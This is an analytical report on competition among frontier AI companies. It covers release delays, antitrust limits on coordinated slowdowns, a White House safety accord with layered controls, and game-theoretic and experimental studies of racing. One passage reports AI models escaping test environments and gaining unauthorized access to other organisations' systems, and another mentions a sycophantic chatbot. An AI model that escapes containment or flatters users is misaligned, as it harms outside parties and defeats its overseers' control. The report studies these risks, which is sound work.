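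On the other hand, the threshold would spare small developers, and Anthropic's largest competitors can also afford the testing. Anthropic was also the first company to suffer from government power over releases, when the White House shut down Fable in June 2026. Amodei had asked for protection against arbitrary decisions, but the government used its power without that protection in place. This suggests that Anthropic could not rely on regulation to work in its favor.

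### The race to the top

Amodei describes Anthropic's strategy as a "race to the top". In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), he wrote that this means showing that a responsible practice is possible and then using competition to spread it, rather than building safe AI before others build unsafe AI. For example, when a candidate chooses Anthropic because of a safety practice, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. He said that after a few such conversations, those companies almost always become more interested in the practice.

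There is some evidence that companies copy one another's safety policies. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of Anthropic's first one, and Anthropic says that its framework and others like it helped to shape laws in California, New York and the European Union. But those frameworks were relatively easy to write, and when Anthropic's looked likely to become burdensome, the company made its promises conditional on what other companies did. It would have had less need to do so if competition reliably raised safety standards across the industry.

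Customers can also push companies toward looser safeguards. Amodei said that Anthropic's safeguards against biological weapons are so strict that biologists joke about them, and that competitors sometimes use this to win sales. A researcher who cannot get an answer about a harmless virus has a reason to switch to a company with looser filters. Recruits may prefer a strict company, but the company needs revenue from customers to pay for computing.

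Amodei also admits that a company in the lead speeds up the whole field, yet the strategy works best when the careful company leads, because others then have more reason to imitate it. He believes Anthropic's record justifies the trade-off. He bases this partly on a list of nine costly decisions that he published on X in October, including the delay of Mythos and a refusal to serve companies under Chinese control.

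Amodei was answering Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, an advocacy group. Anthropic had responded to criticism of its leaked AI safety bill, and Calvin thought the response was "still not really engaging with the heart" of the issue. Amodei conceded that the company could have handled some of Calvin's points better. A list of sacrifices is a partial answer to such critics. It shows that Anthropic gave up money, but not that the industry became safer than it would have been without Anthropic at the front, because nobody knows how fast OpenAI and Google would have moved with one less competitor.

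### What a delay achieves when rivals catch up

In October, Anthropic said that GLM-5.3, a Chinese model, nearly matched Mythos at exploiting software flaws. That was about eight months after Anthropic first had Mythos and four months after it released models of that class to the public. Delaying the release may have achieved little, because the ability spread anyway.

It could still have been useful. Suppose the new model can find 1,000 serious flaws in widely used software, and companies with early access repair 10% of the remaining flaws each month. A competitor releases an equally good model after eight months.

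| First company releases after | Flaws left when attackers first get such a model |
|---|---|
| No delay | 1,000 |
| 4 months | 656 |
| 8 months | 430 |
| 12 months | 430 |

A four-month delay removes about a third of the targets before attackers can use the model. Waiting from the eighth month to the twelfth achieves nothing, since attackers will already be using the competitor's model. A company that waits alone can therefore usefully delay for at most its lead over the next developer, minus whatever time it needs to stay ahead. The example also assumes that the partners spend the time repairing software. If they don't, the delay only postpones the attacks.

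The lead may depend on the delay. Developers can train a model partly on a better model's answers, so keeping Mythos from the public may have slowed its imitators a little. It may also have shown them what was possible and encouraged them to hurry. Both effects are hard to measure.

Delaying a release does much less to address the danger that worried Amodei in September, because it would not prevent an accident during testing. In four cases, Anthropic's Claude models had reached the internet from test environments and gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems. Meta and OpenAI had disclosed similar incidents. A company that pauses training, as OpenAI did, can prevent such an accident of its own even if every competitor carries on, provided it uses the time to improve its containment.

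Amodei hoped to gain a year or two for research on controlling AI. If competitors are about eight months behind, no company can gain that much time by stopping alone, because others will build similar systems sooner. Several companies would have to slow down together.

### Why the companies cannot simply agree

Competition law makes such an agreement risky. In the United States, the Sherman Act of 1890 forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts treat plain agreements to fix prices or limit output as illegal without asking whether they did any good. Suppose three AI companies promise one another not to release their next models before March, the same promise a cartel would make to save money on research. Customers who would have had a better product in January must wait, and none of the three has to worry about losing them in the meantime.

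A good motive offers little protection under antitrust law. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers had agreed not to compete on price for contracts and argued that low bids would lead to unsafe buildings. The Supreme Court rejected the defense that competition itself was dangerous. Informal approval from officials doesn't help much either. In *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil* (1940), the court upheld the convictions of oil companies that said the government had known of their scheme to support prices. Customers who win an antitrust case in the United States can collect three times their losses, so AI companies would have to fear private lawsuits even if the Justice Department approved an agreement among them.

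European competition law also covers agreements about technology. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million because they had agreed with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust better than the law required. That agreement left the air dirtier, while a slowdown in AI would be meant to protect the public. But the case shows that companies can break competition law by agreeing to hold back a technology, even if they never discuss prices.

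Other kinds of cooperation are much safer. Companies can usually share warnings about security flaws or develop a common test for whether a model could help make a biological weapon, as long as each still decides for itself when to release its products. A company can also act alone, as Anthropic did when it publicly promised to match its competitors' safety. Such a promise requires no agreement, although regulators might become suspicious if several companies used similar statements to arrange a slowdown. Altman and Brockman's proposal is riskier because the companies would agree on the limit itself. Amodei wrote in September that some useful forms of coordination were "legally challenging" and would need government support.

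A law that limited everyone would avoid the problem, because the companies would be obeying the government rather than making a deal with one another. In November Amodei outlined such a law, which would include risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators inside the companies, a slower pace at the frontier, and speed limits to stop AI from taking over its own development completely. Amodei said that Anthropic had begun to follow these principles voluntarily.

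Congress could instead exempt safety agreements from competition law. The Defense Production Act is a precedent. It lets the government sponsor voluntary agreements between companies when it finds a threat to national defense, and companies that follow such an agreement can use it as a defense against antitrust claims. The Federal Emergency Management Agency set one up in 2020 so that manufacturers could coordinate supplies of medical equipment during the pandemic. The act would be an awkward fit for AI safety, because it exists mainly to increase production.

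Companies that meet under an exemption to discuss how fast to improve their models could easily end up discussing prices, or setting limits that suit the leaders and keep newcomers out. The exemption would need to be narrow, with officials at the meetings and evaluators who could check that the companies were using the time for safety. An agreement also wouldn't bind the maker of GLM-5.3, so American companies might agree to slow down and still have only about eight months.

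### The White House accord

On September 29, President Trump and executives from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, "super intelligence" being the administration's new name for AI. According to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, companies that train and deploy frontier models should set up four layers of control:

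1. Internal controls monitor what a model can do and how it behaves during training and use, including whether it hacks systems it was not meant to touch.
2. An internal team checks that those controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator also checks the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from all of them and makes sure that the company acts.

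The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards. They can use these meetings for the less risky kinds of cooperation, but a president's signature on a voluntary accord does not exempt them from competition law if they also discuss release dates.

The accord creates no legal requirements, though it mentions that laws or regulations may eventually make sense. Trump called it "morally binding" and said that the companies should police themselves. David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, presented the accord as proof that the companies were accepting responsibility, while Amodei told reporters it was only "a start", Basu reported.

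The accord's layers would address some of the failures of earlier years. For example, an OpenAI director learned only by chance that Microsoft had tested GPT-4 in India without approval. Under the accord, a board committee should hear of such a breach from people whose job is to look for it. But the outside auditor reports to the company's own directors, who must also consider its revenue, and the accord sets no penalty if they ignore the report. An auditor who checks a company's controls may also see much less than the evaluators Amodei proposed, who would work inside the company with access like an employee's.

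The accord does not limit how capable a model may be or how fast a company may develop the next one, which was the main request in Amodei's essay 17 days earlier. Microsoft, which now trains its own models, did not sign, and neither did any Chinese company.

On December 3 the White House gave the six companies until December 31 to form their internal teams and hire outside auditors, Reuters reported. Minimum standards for the internal controls are not due until January 31, 2027, so the auditors may start work before the standards are set.

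## What models and experiments say about racing and safety

Researchers have studied how competition affects safety using mathematical models in which they can add or remove competitors, and one experiment in which people raced each other for small sums of money. They do this because they cannot observe how AI companies would have behaved since ChatGPT's release with one fewer competitor. This research can show how a rival might make a company less careful, but its estimates of how much less careful depend heavily on the researchers' assumptions.

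### A race with one winner

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race between n teams to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and µ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

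A team's payoff is 1 if its own AI works, 0 after a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival's AI works, where e measures hostility between teams. When e is 0, a team does not care who wins, and when e is 1, a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster. When µ is large, the teams' capabilities tend to be far apart, so dropping precautions seldom changes who wins.

Suppose no team knows any capability, even its own. A team that lowers its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/µ. Winning instead of losing to a rival is worth s − s(1 − e) = se, so the expected gain is εse/µ. But the team would have won anyway with probability 1/n, and in that case it has made a disaster more likely by ε, for an expected loss of ε/n. The gain and loss are equal at s = µ/(en). This is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no team can do better by changing only its own safety.

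Armstrong and colleagues also solved the race for teams that know their own capability, x, and for teams that know everyone's. With full knowledge, the winner's safety depends on its lead over the second team, Δ. Safety can never exceed 1, so the formulas change when µ is large:

| What teams know | Winner's safety | Chance of disaster, small µ | Chance of disaster, large µ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | µ/(en) | 1 − µ/(en) | 0, if µ ≥ en |
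| Their own | x/(en − e + 1) | 1 − µn/((n + 1)(en − e + 1)) | (en − e + 1)ⁿ/((n + 1)µⁿ), if µ ≥ en − e + 1 |
| Everyone's | Δ/e | 1 − µ/(e(n + 1)) | 1 − µ/(e(n + 1)) + (µ − e)ⁿ⁺¹/(e(n + 1)µⁿ), if µ ≥ e |

For example, in a race between two teams with µ = 1 and e = 1, team A might have a capability of 0.8 and team B 0.5. If neither team knows its own capability or the other's, both choose a safety of 0.5, and A wins with a 50% chance of disaster. If each knows only its own, A chooses 0.4 and B chooses 0.25, and A wins with a 60% chance of disaster. If both know both, A chooses a safety of only 0.3, because at any higher level B could win by dropping all its precautions. The chance of disaster is then 70%.

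Averaged over all possible capabilities, the formulas give these chances of disaster:

| Race | Nobody's capability known | Own known | Everyone's known |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 1, µ = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Five teams, e = 1, µ = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| Two teams, e = 0.5, µ = 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Two teams, e = 1, µ = 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |

Less hostility between teams always makes the race safer, and the race is also safer when no team knows any team's capability, including its own. Adding teams usually makes the race more dangerous, but it can make it safer when each team knows only its own capability. In that case, only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to beat four rivals than one. With µ = 5 and e = 0.5, going from two teams to five cuts the chance of disaster from 3% to 1.3%.

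Parts of the model fit the history of chatbots. Google relaxed its reviews after ChatGPT showed what a rival could do, much as knowledge does harm in the model. Anthropic held Mythos back while it was months ahead, as the model predicts for a leader with a large Δ. But the chatbot market has not had a single winner. Bing Chat reached the public before Bard and gained Microsoft about one percentage point of the search market, while ChatGPT and Gemini both have hundreds of millions of users. If a company can prosper in second place, e is lower and the model predicts more caution. The model also gives each team only one decision, so teams cannot respond to a rival's move.

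### When rivals can respond

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two companies that can change speed at any time. Safety research advances at a fixed rate, more slowly than a company that races. Whenever the more advanced company is ahead of safety research, both companies risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits.

Suppose two firms' profits would grow 20% a year if both raced and 10% if both kept pace with safety research. Racing is worth less to them than keeping pace if it carries the equivalent of a constant disaster risk above 10% a year. In general, this is true when the risk exceeds (1 − g)(α − β), where g is the speed of safety research as a fraction of racing speed and α − β is the rate at which profits grow when both race.

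Even above that level, a company may be tempted to pull ahead of a rival that has slowed down. Fudenberg and Koh found that racing is the only equilibrium when risk is low, pacing is the only one when risk is high, and both are equilibria in between. Under pacing, the company behind races to catch up, while the leader stops once it is a chosen distance ahead of safety research and waits.

Knowing about rivals' capabilities helps companies sustain pacing in Fudenberg and Koh's model, whereas it reduces safety in *Racing to the Precipice*. If companies can hide new capabilities until they release a product, one that cheats can build a larger lead before its rival responds, so pacing is harder to sustain. Armstrong's teams have no chance to respond, and they use what they know about a close rival only to decide how much safety to give up. Whether openness helps therefore depends on whether companies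 can act on what they learn, and real companies can. Anthropic had Mythos-class models for about four months before the public did, so the delay that concerns Fudenberg and Koh is realistic.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) presents a bleaker model, in which companies race no matter how large the catastrophe would be, because the shared loss cancels out when a company compares moving first with moving second. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the leading company can lower the risk by pausing, so the size of the catastrophe still affects its choice.

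The change between 2023 and 2026 fits Fudenberg and Koh's model fairly well. A chatbot's false claims about a telescope threatened its owner's reputation but not the whole industry, and companies raced. They began calling for a slower pace after AI agents broke into outside systems. But in the model, high risk makes companies slow down without an agreement, and Amodei and others asked for common rules and government help. They may have thought the risk was still in the middle range, where each company has to trust the other to hold back.

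### People playing the race

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, recruited 471 people online, of whom 340 finished. Each played a company racing against one other person. In every round both players chose Safe or Unsafe development at the same time:

| Choice | Points if the rival chose Safe | Points if the rival chose Unsafe | Steps forward |
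|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 1 | 0.6 | 1 |
| Unsafe | 2.4 | 2 | 1.5 |

The race lasted at least five rounds, and from then on each round had a 20% chance of being the last. The player with the most steps won 100 points, worth £2, and tied players shared them. But a winner could suffer a "setback" and lose everything. The chance of a setback was a maximum risk multiplied by the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe. The maximum was 10% for some pairs, 60% for others and 90% for the rest.

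Two players who always chose Safe could each expect 59 points. If both always chose Unsafe, each could expect 61 points when the maximum risk was 10%, 27 when it was 60% and 7 when it was 90%. Yet after the first round, people in these three groups chose Unsafe 64%, 56% and 56% of the time. The researchers had planned in advance to compare the 60% and 90% groups, and they found practically no difference (a standardized effect of 0.03, where 0.2 usually counts as small). The 10% group chose Unsafe somewhat more often than the others, with effects of about 0.3. Players' attitudes to risk, measured before the race with a choice of gambles, did not predict how they played.

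The rival's last move mattered more. In the main analysis, the odds of choosing Unsafe were roughly twice as high when the rival had just done so, enough to raise a 50% chance to 67%. The researchers looked for this pattern only after their planned tests had failed, and in the statistical model they had planned, it was weaker and just missed statistical significance.

The evidence about falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. After a round in which both players chose Safe, each step a player was ahead lowered their odds of choosing Unsafe by about 26%. This result was barely statistically significant, and it disappeared when the researchers excluded first-round choices. After a round in which a player chose Unsafe, the estimates instead suggest that leaders were slightly more likely to choose Unsafe again.

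The rules may also explain part of the effect. Only a winner or a tied player could suffer a setback, so a player who was behind could take risks without consequence unless they caught up. Companies can suffer setbacks even when they are behind. Google was behind when Bard made its mistake about the telescope, and Alphabet's shares fell.

A game like this can show that people readily match a rival's risky move even when they have no shareholders and only a few pounds at stake. That makes it more believable that Google's managers reacted to ChatGPT in the same way. It cannot show how strongly companies react, because the players had no safety reviewers, regulators or customers, and their risks hurt nobody else. Every player also had a rival, so the experiment did not measure how people behave without one. In a follow-up, *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026), language models played the same game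 and adopted more extreme strategies than people did, so they would be poor substitutes for human players.

### What a month of delay is worth

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, tried to measure how much competition speeds up AI development. In the model, three companies divide their computing power between customers, safety research and research on more capable models. They race from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. A catastrophe at any company destroys the value of all three. One company wins a commercial prize, and a company that arrives early has better odds of winning it.

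Going slower gives safety research more time before each new level of capability. Gan measures the benefit of one more month's delay by how much it reduces cumulative hazard, the risk added up over the whole period. A cumulative hazard of 12%, for example, means about an 11% chance of catastrophe.

If one rule set the same pace for every company, a month's delay would only postpone their income, a loss Gan puts at 0.25%. Delay would then be worthwhile whenever a month cut the hazard by more than 0.25%. A company that chooses its own pace also loses ground to its rivals, which adds 2.5% a month and brings the total loss to 2.75%. It counts only a third of the hazard its research creates, because the other two companies bear the rest. It will therefore accept a month's delay only if that cuts the hazard by at least three times 2.75%, or about 8.3%.

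In general the two hurdles are r and Nr + κ(N − 1)π. Here N is the number of companies, r is the monthly cost of waiting, κ is how strongly a month's head start improves the odds of winning, and π is the prize's share of the industry's total value. Gan calls the gap between them the racing wedge. A month that cut the hazard by 2% would fall inside it, so the companies would accept the delay together and refuse it separately. The hurdles lead to very different outcomes:

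| Situation | Computing power for capability research | Length of the race | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three companies race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Two companies race | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
| Four or five companies race | 95% | 15 months | 81% |
| Three companies, but speed does not affect the prize | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Common rule with at most 12 months' delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |

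Making the prize independent of speed lowers the chance of catastrophe by 63 percentage points, compared with 69 for a common rule. Gan therefore claims that removing the contest closes over 90% of the gap.

### How much depends on the assumptions

Gan assumed the 75% risk in an 18-month race between three companies, taking the figure from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan then chose κ so that racing companies would put half their computing power into capability research. Any speed that the model's other forces don't explain therefore counts as an effect of the contest. If companies actually hurry because they think the danger is small or because their investors are impatient, the calculation wrongly attributes that to the contest.

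The 90% figure also depends on removing the contest first. If each company first has to count all the hazard from its own research, the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 33%, and removing the contest after that closes only 39% of the original gap. The average of the two orders is 65%. With an assumed risk of 25% instead of 75%, removing the contest closes 69% of the gap if done first and 20% if done second, an average of 44%.

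If the risk is below about 12%, Gan's model can explain why companies devote half their computing power to capability research even without competition. The surveys of AI researchers that Gan cites put the median risk at 5% to 10%, although they did not cover a race this fast. The model therefore cannot show whether rivalry or a low estimate of the danger drives the companies, which may be the most important open question.

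The finding that more companies mean more total risk is more robust. In the main version of Gan's model, the industry's total hazard at a given pace does not depend on the number of companies. If each additional company instead adds its own hazard, companies sometimes race less hard as their number grows, but total risk still rises in every case Gan calculated, from one company to five. These are numerical results, not a general proof, and *Racing to the Precipice* contains an exception.

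Delay helps only if safety research makes later models safer. Otherwise, a slower race just prolongs the danger, and even a common rule would not slow the race.

Gan also found that one company's restraint achieves much less than a common rule. If one of the three slows to the common rule's pace, the other two cut their research share only from 50% to 35%, and the reduction in risk is 27% of what it would be if the rule bound all three. Amodei likewise made only modest claims about what holding back the first Claude had achieved.

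Gan applied the model to the White House accord, which covers safety controls but not speed. If every company raised its safety research from 5% to 25% of its computing power, the companies would also race harder, and the risk would fall only from 75% to 54%. With the same safety research and a common limit on speed, the risk would be about 4%.

Gan also finds that if every company published its findings immediately, none could get ahead and all would slow to a common pace. DeepSeek's R1 had nearly the opposite effect, since Altman responded by promising earlier releases. But R1 was a single model that DeepSeek published when it was ready, and Gan acknowledges that delayed or partial publication would leave some of the competition in place.

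An early start has affected market share less predictably than the model assumes. With Gan's value for κ, ChatGPT's 16-week head start over Bard would multiply OpenAI's odds against Google by about 1.3. ChatGPT's lead over Gemini in the app market was initially much larger than that, but it shrank sharply during 2025. App share only roughly represents Gan's prize, but the change suggests that product quality and distribution can outweigh an early start.

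None of these models includes an incumbent that loses sales by launching. Fudenberg and Koh assume that a company's own progress always raises its profits, and Gan leaves out income from customers during the race. But Google had a commercial reason to move slowly in search, unrelated to catastrophe. Anyone who applied these models to Google's behavior before 2022 could mistake an effort to protect its advertising or reputation for concern about safety.

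### When caution pays

Drug companies also gain from reaching the market early, yet they do not usually race to sell untested medicines. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) attributes this to the fact that a company that cuts corners bears much of the damage itself. Regulators can refuse a dangerous drug, injured patients can sue, and doctors and patients can avoid a company they no longer trust.

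The same pressures apply to AI, but Askell and colleagues, who all worked at OpenAI, thought the pressures were weaker there. Customers reward safety only if they can recognize it. When AI Overviews suggested putting glue on pizza, the mistake was obvious to users, and Google changed the feature within weeks. Flattery is harder to recognize as a fault, as the sycophantic version of GPT-4o showed. Customers have even less reason to avoid a model that is dangerous mainly to other people, such as one that helps criminals break into a hospital's computers.

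Lawsuits can make a company pay for harm to outsiders as well as customers. According to an article in Lawfare, the threat of large judgments or settlements can push AI developers toward safer practices, but regulation would probably work better if society had to choose between the two. Courts can be slow, as the Raine case shows. A company also cannot pay more than it and its insurers have, so the threat of a lawsuit is weakest for the largest disasters.

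Regulators may be no better than customers at judging what a model can do. Askell and colleagues warned that poor rules could discourage useful products or add to the danger, and that AI companies might move to countries with looser rules.

Competition is good for the public when customers can judge what they are buying and bear most of the consequences themselves. A price war, for example, benefits nearly everyone except the companies in it. Competition over chatbots has brought similar gains, such as free web search in ChatGPT and a Google search box that accepts long questions. A rule that slowed all competition to prevent dangerous releases would sacrifice some of these improvements.

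Companies also have less reason to race if being first is worth little. Askell and colleagues noted that later entrants can build on the leader's research, see what customers want and wait for clearer regulation. Google caught up with OpenAI after a late start, and Apple waited and then bought the technology from Google. Companies may still hurry if their managers believe being first is decisive, as Schillace did at Microsoft.

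When speed does matter, each company may want to be careful and still feel unable to wait. OpenAI has written that many companies believe they cannot afford to hold a system back until it is safe, because others might beat them to market. Askell and colleagues call this a collective action problem, and they list five things that make it easier to solve:

- The companies trust one another.
- They all gain a lot if everyone is careful.
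- A careful company loses little if the others are not.
- A careless one gains little from the others' caution.
- Everyone loses a lot if nobody is careful.

The hacking incidents of 2026 made the last condition much easier to believe. They did little to support the third, because a company that pauses alone can still lose customers to companies that don't.

### What experts expect

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports how dangerous specialists thought such competition was. The study used the Delphi method, in which experts give anonymous ratings, see one another's reasons and may then change their answers. The panel had 272 members from 37 countries, and 214 of them completed all three rounds between September and November 2025.

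The experts rated 24 risks, with each expert rating those on topics they knew. The study defined "competitive dynamics" as companies or states racing in ways that make unsafe releases more likely. The experts gave this risk an average severity of 3.49 out of 5, which tied with dangerous capabilities and with weapons and cyberattacks for the highest score. On average, they estimated a 16.6% chance that it would cause a catastrophe by 2030 if companies and governments carried on as before.

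These are opinions, and the definition of catastrophe was broad, including more than a million deaths but also a financial loss of more than $100 billion or severe damage to democracy. The panel gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of such an outcome, so its concern about racing was not unusual. People who volunteer for a study of AI risks may worry about them more than their colleagues do, and Saeri and colleagues note that specialists often give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than skilled forecasters do. The Anh Han, who helped run the racing experiment, is also one of the study's many co-authors, so the opinions are not fully independent of the other research.

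The experts thought that practical, affordable safeguards would reduce the chance of a catastrophe from competition to about 7%, one of the largest falls for any risk. They may have considered racing easier to control than most other dangers, but a risk that starts high also has more room to fall, and the study's results can't separate these explanations. Each expert also had to imagine the safeguards, so it is unclear whether they had in mind better testing, stricter liability or a limit on speed.
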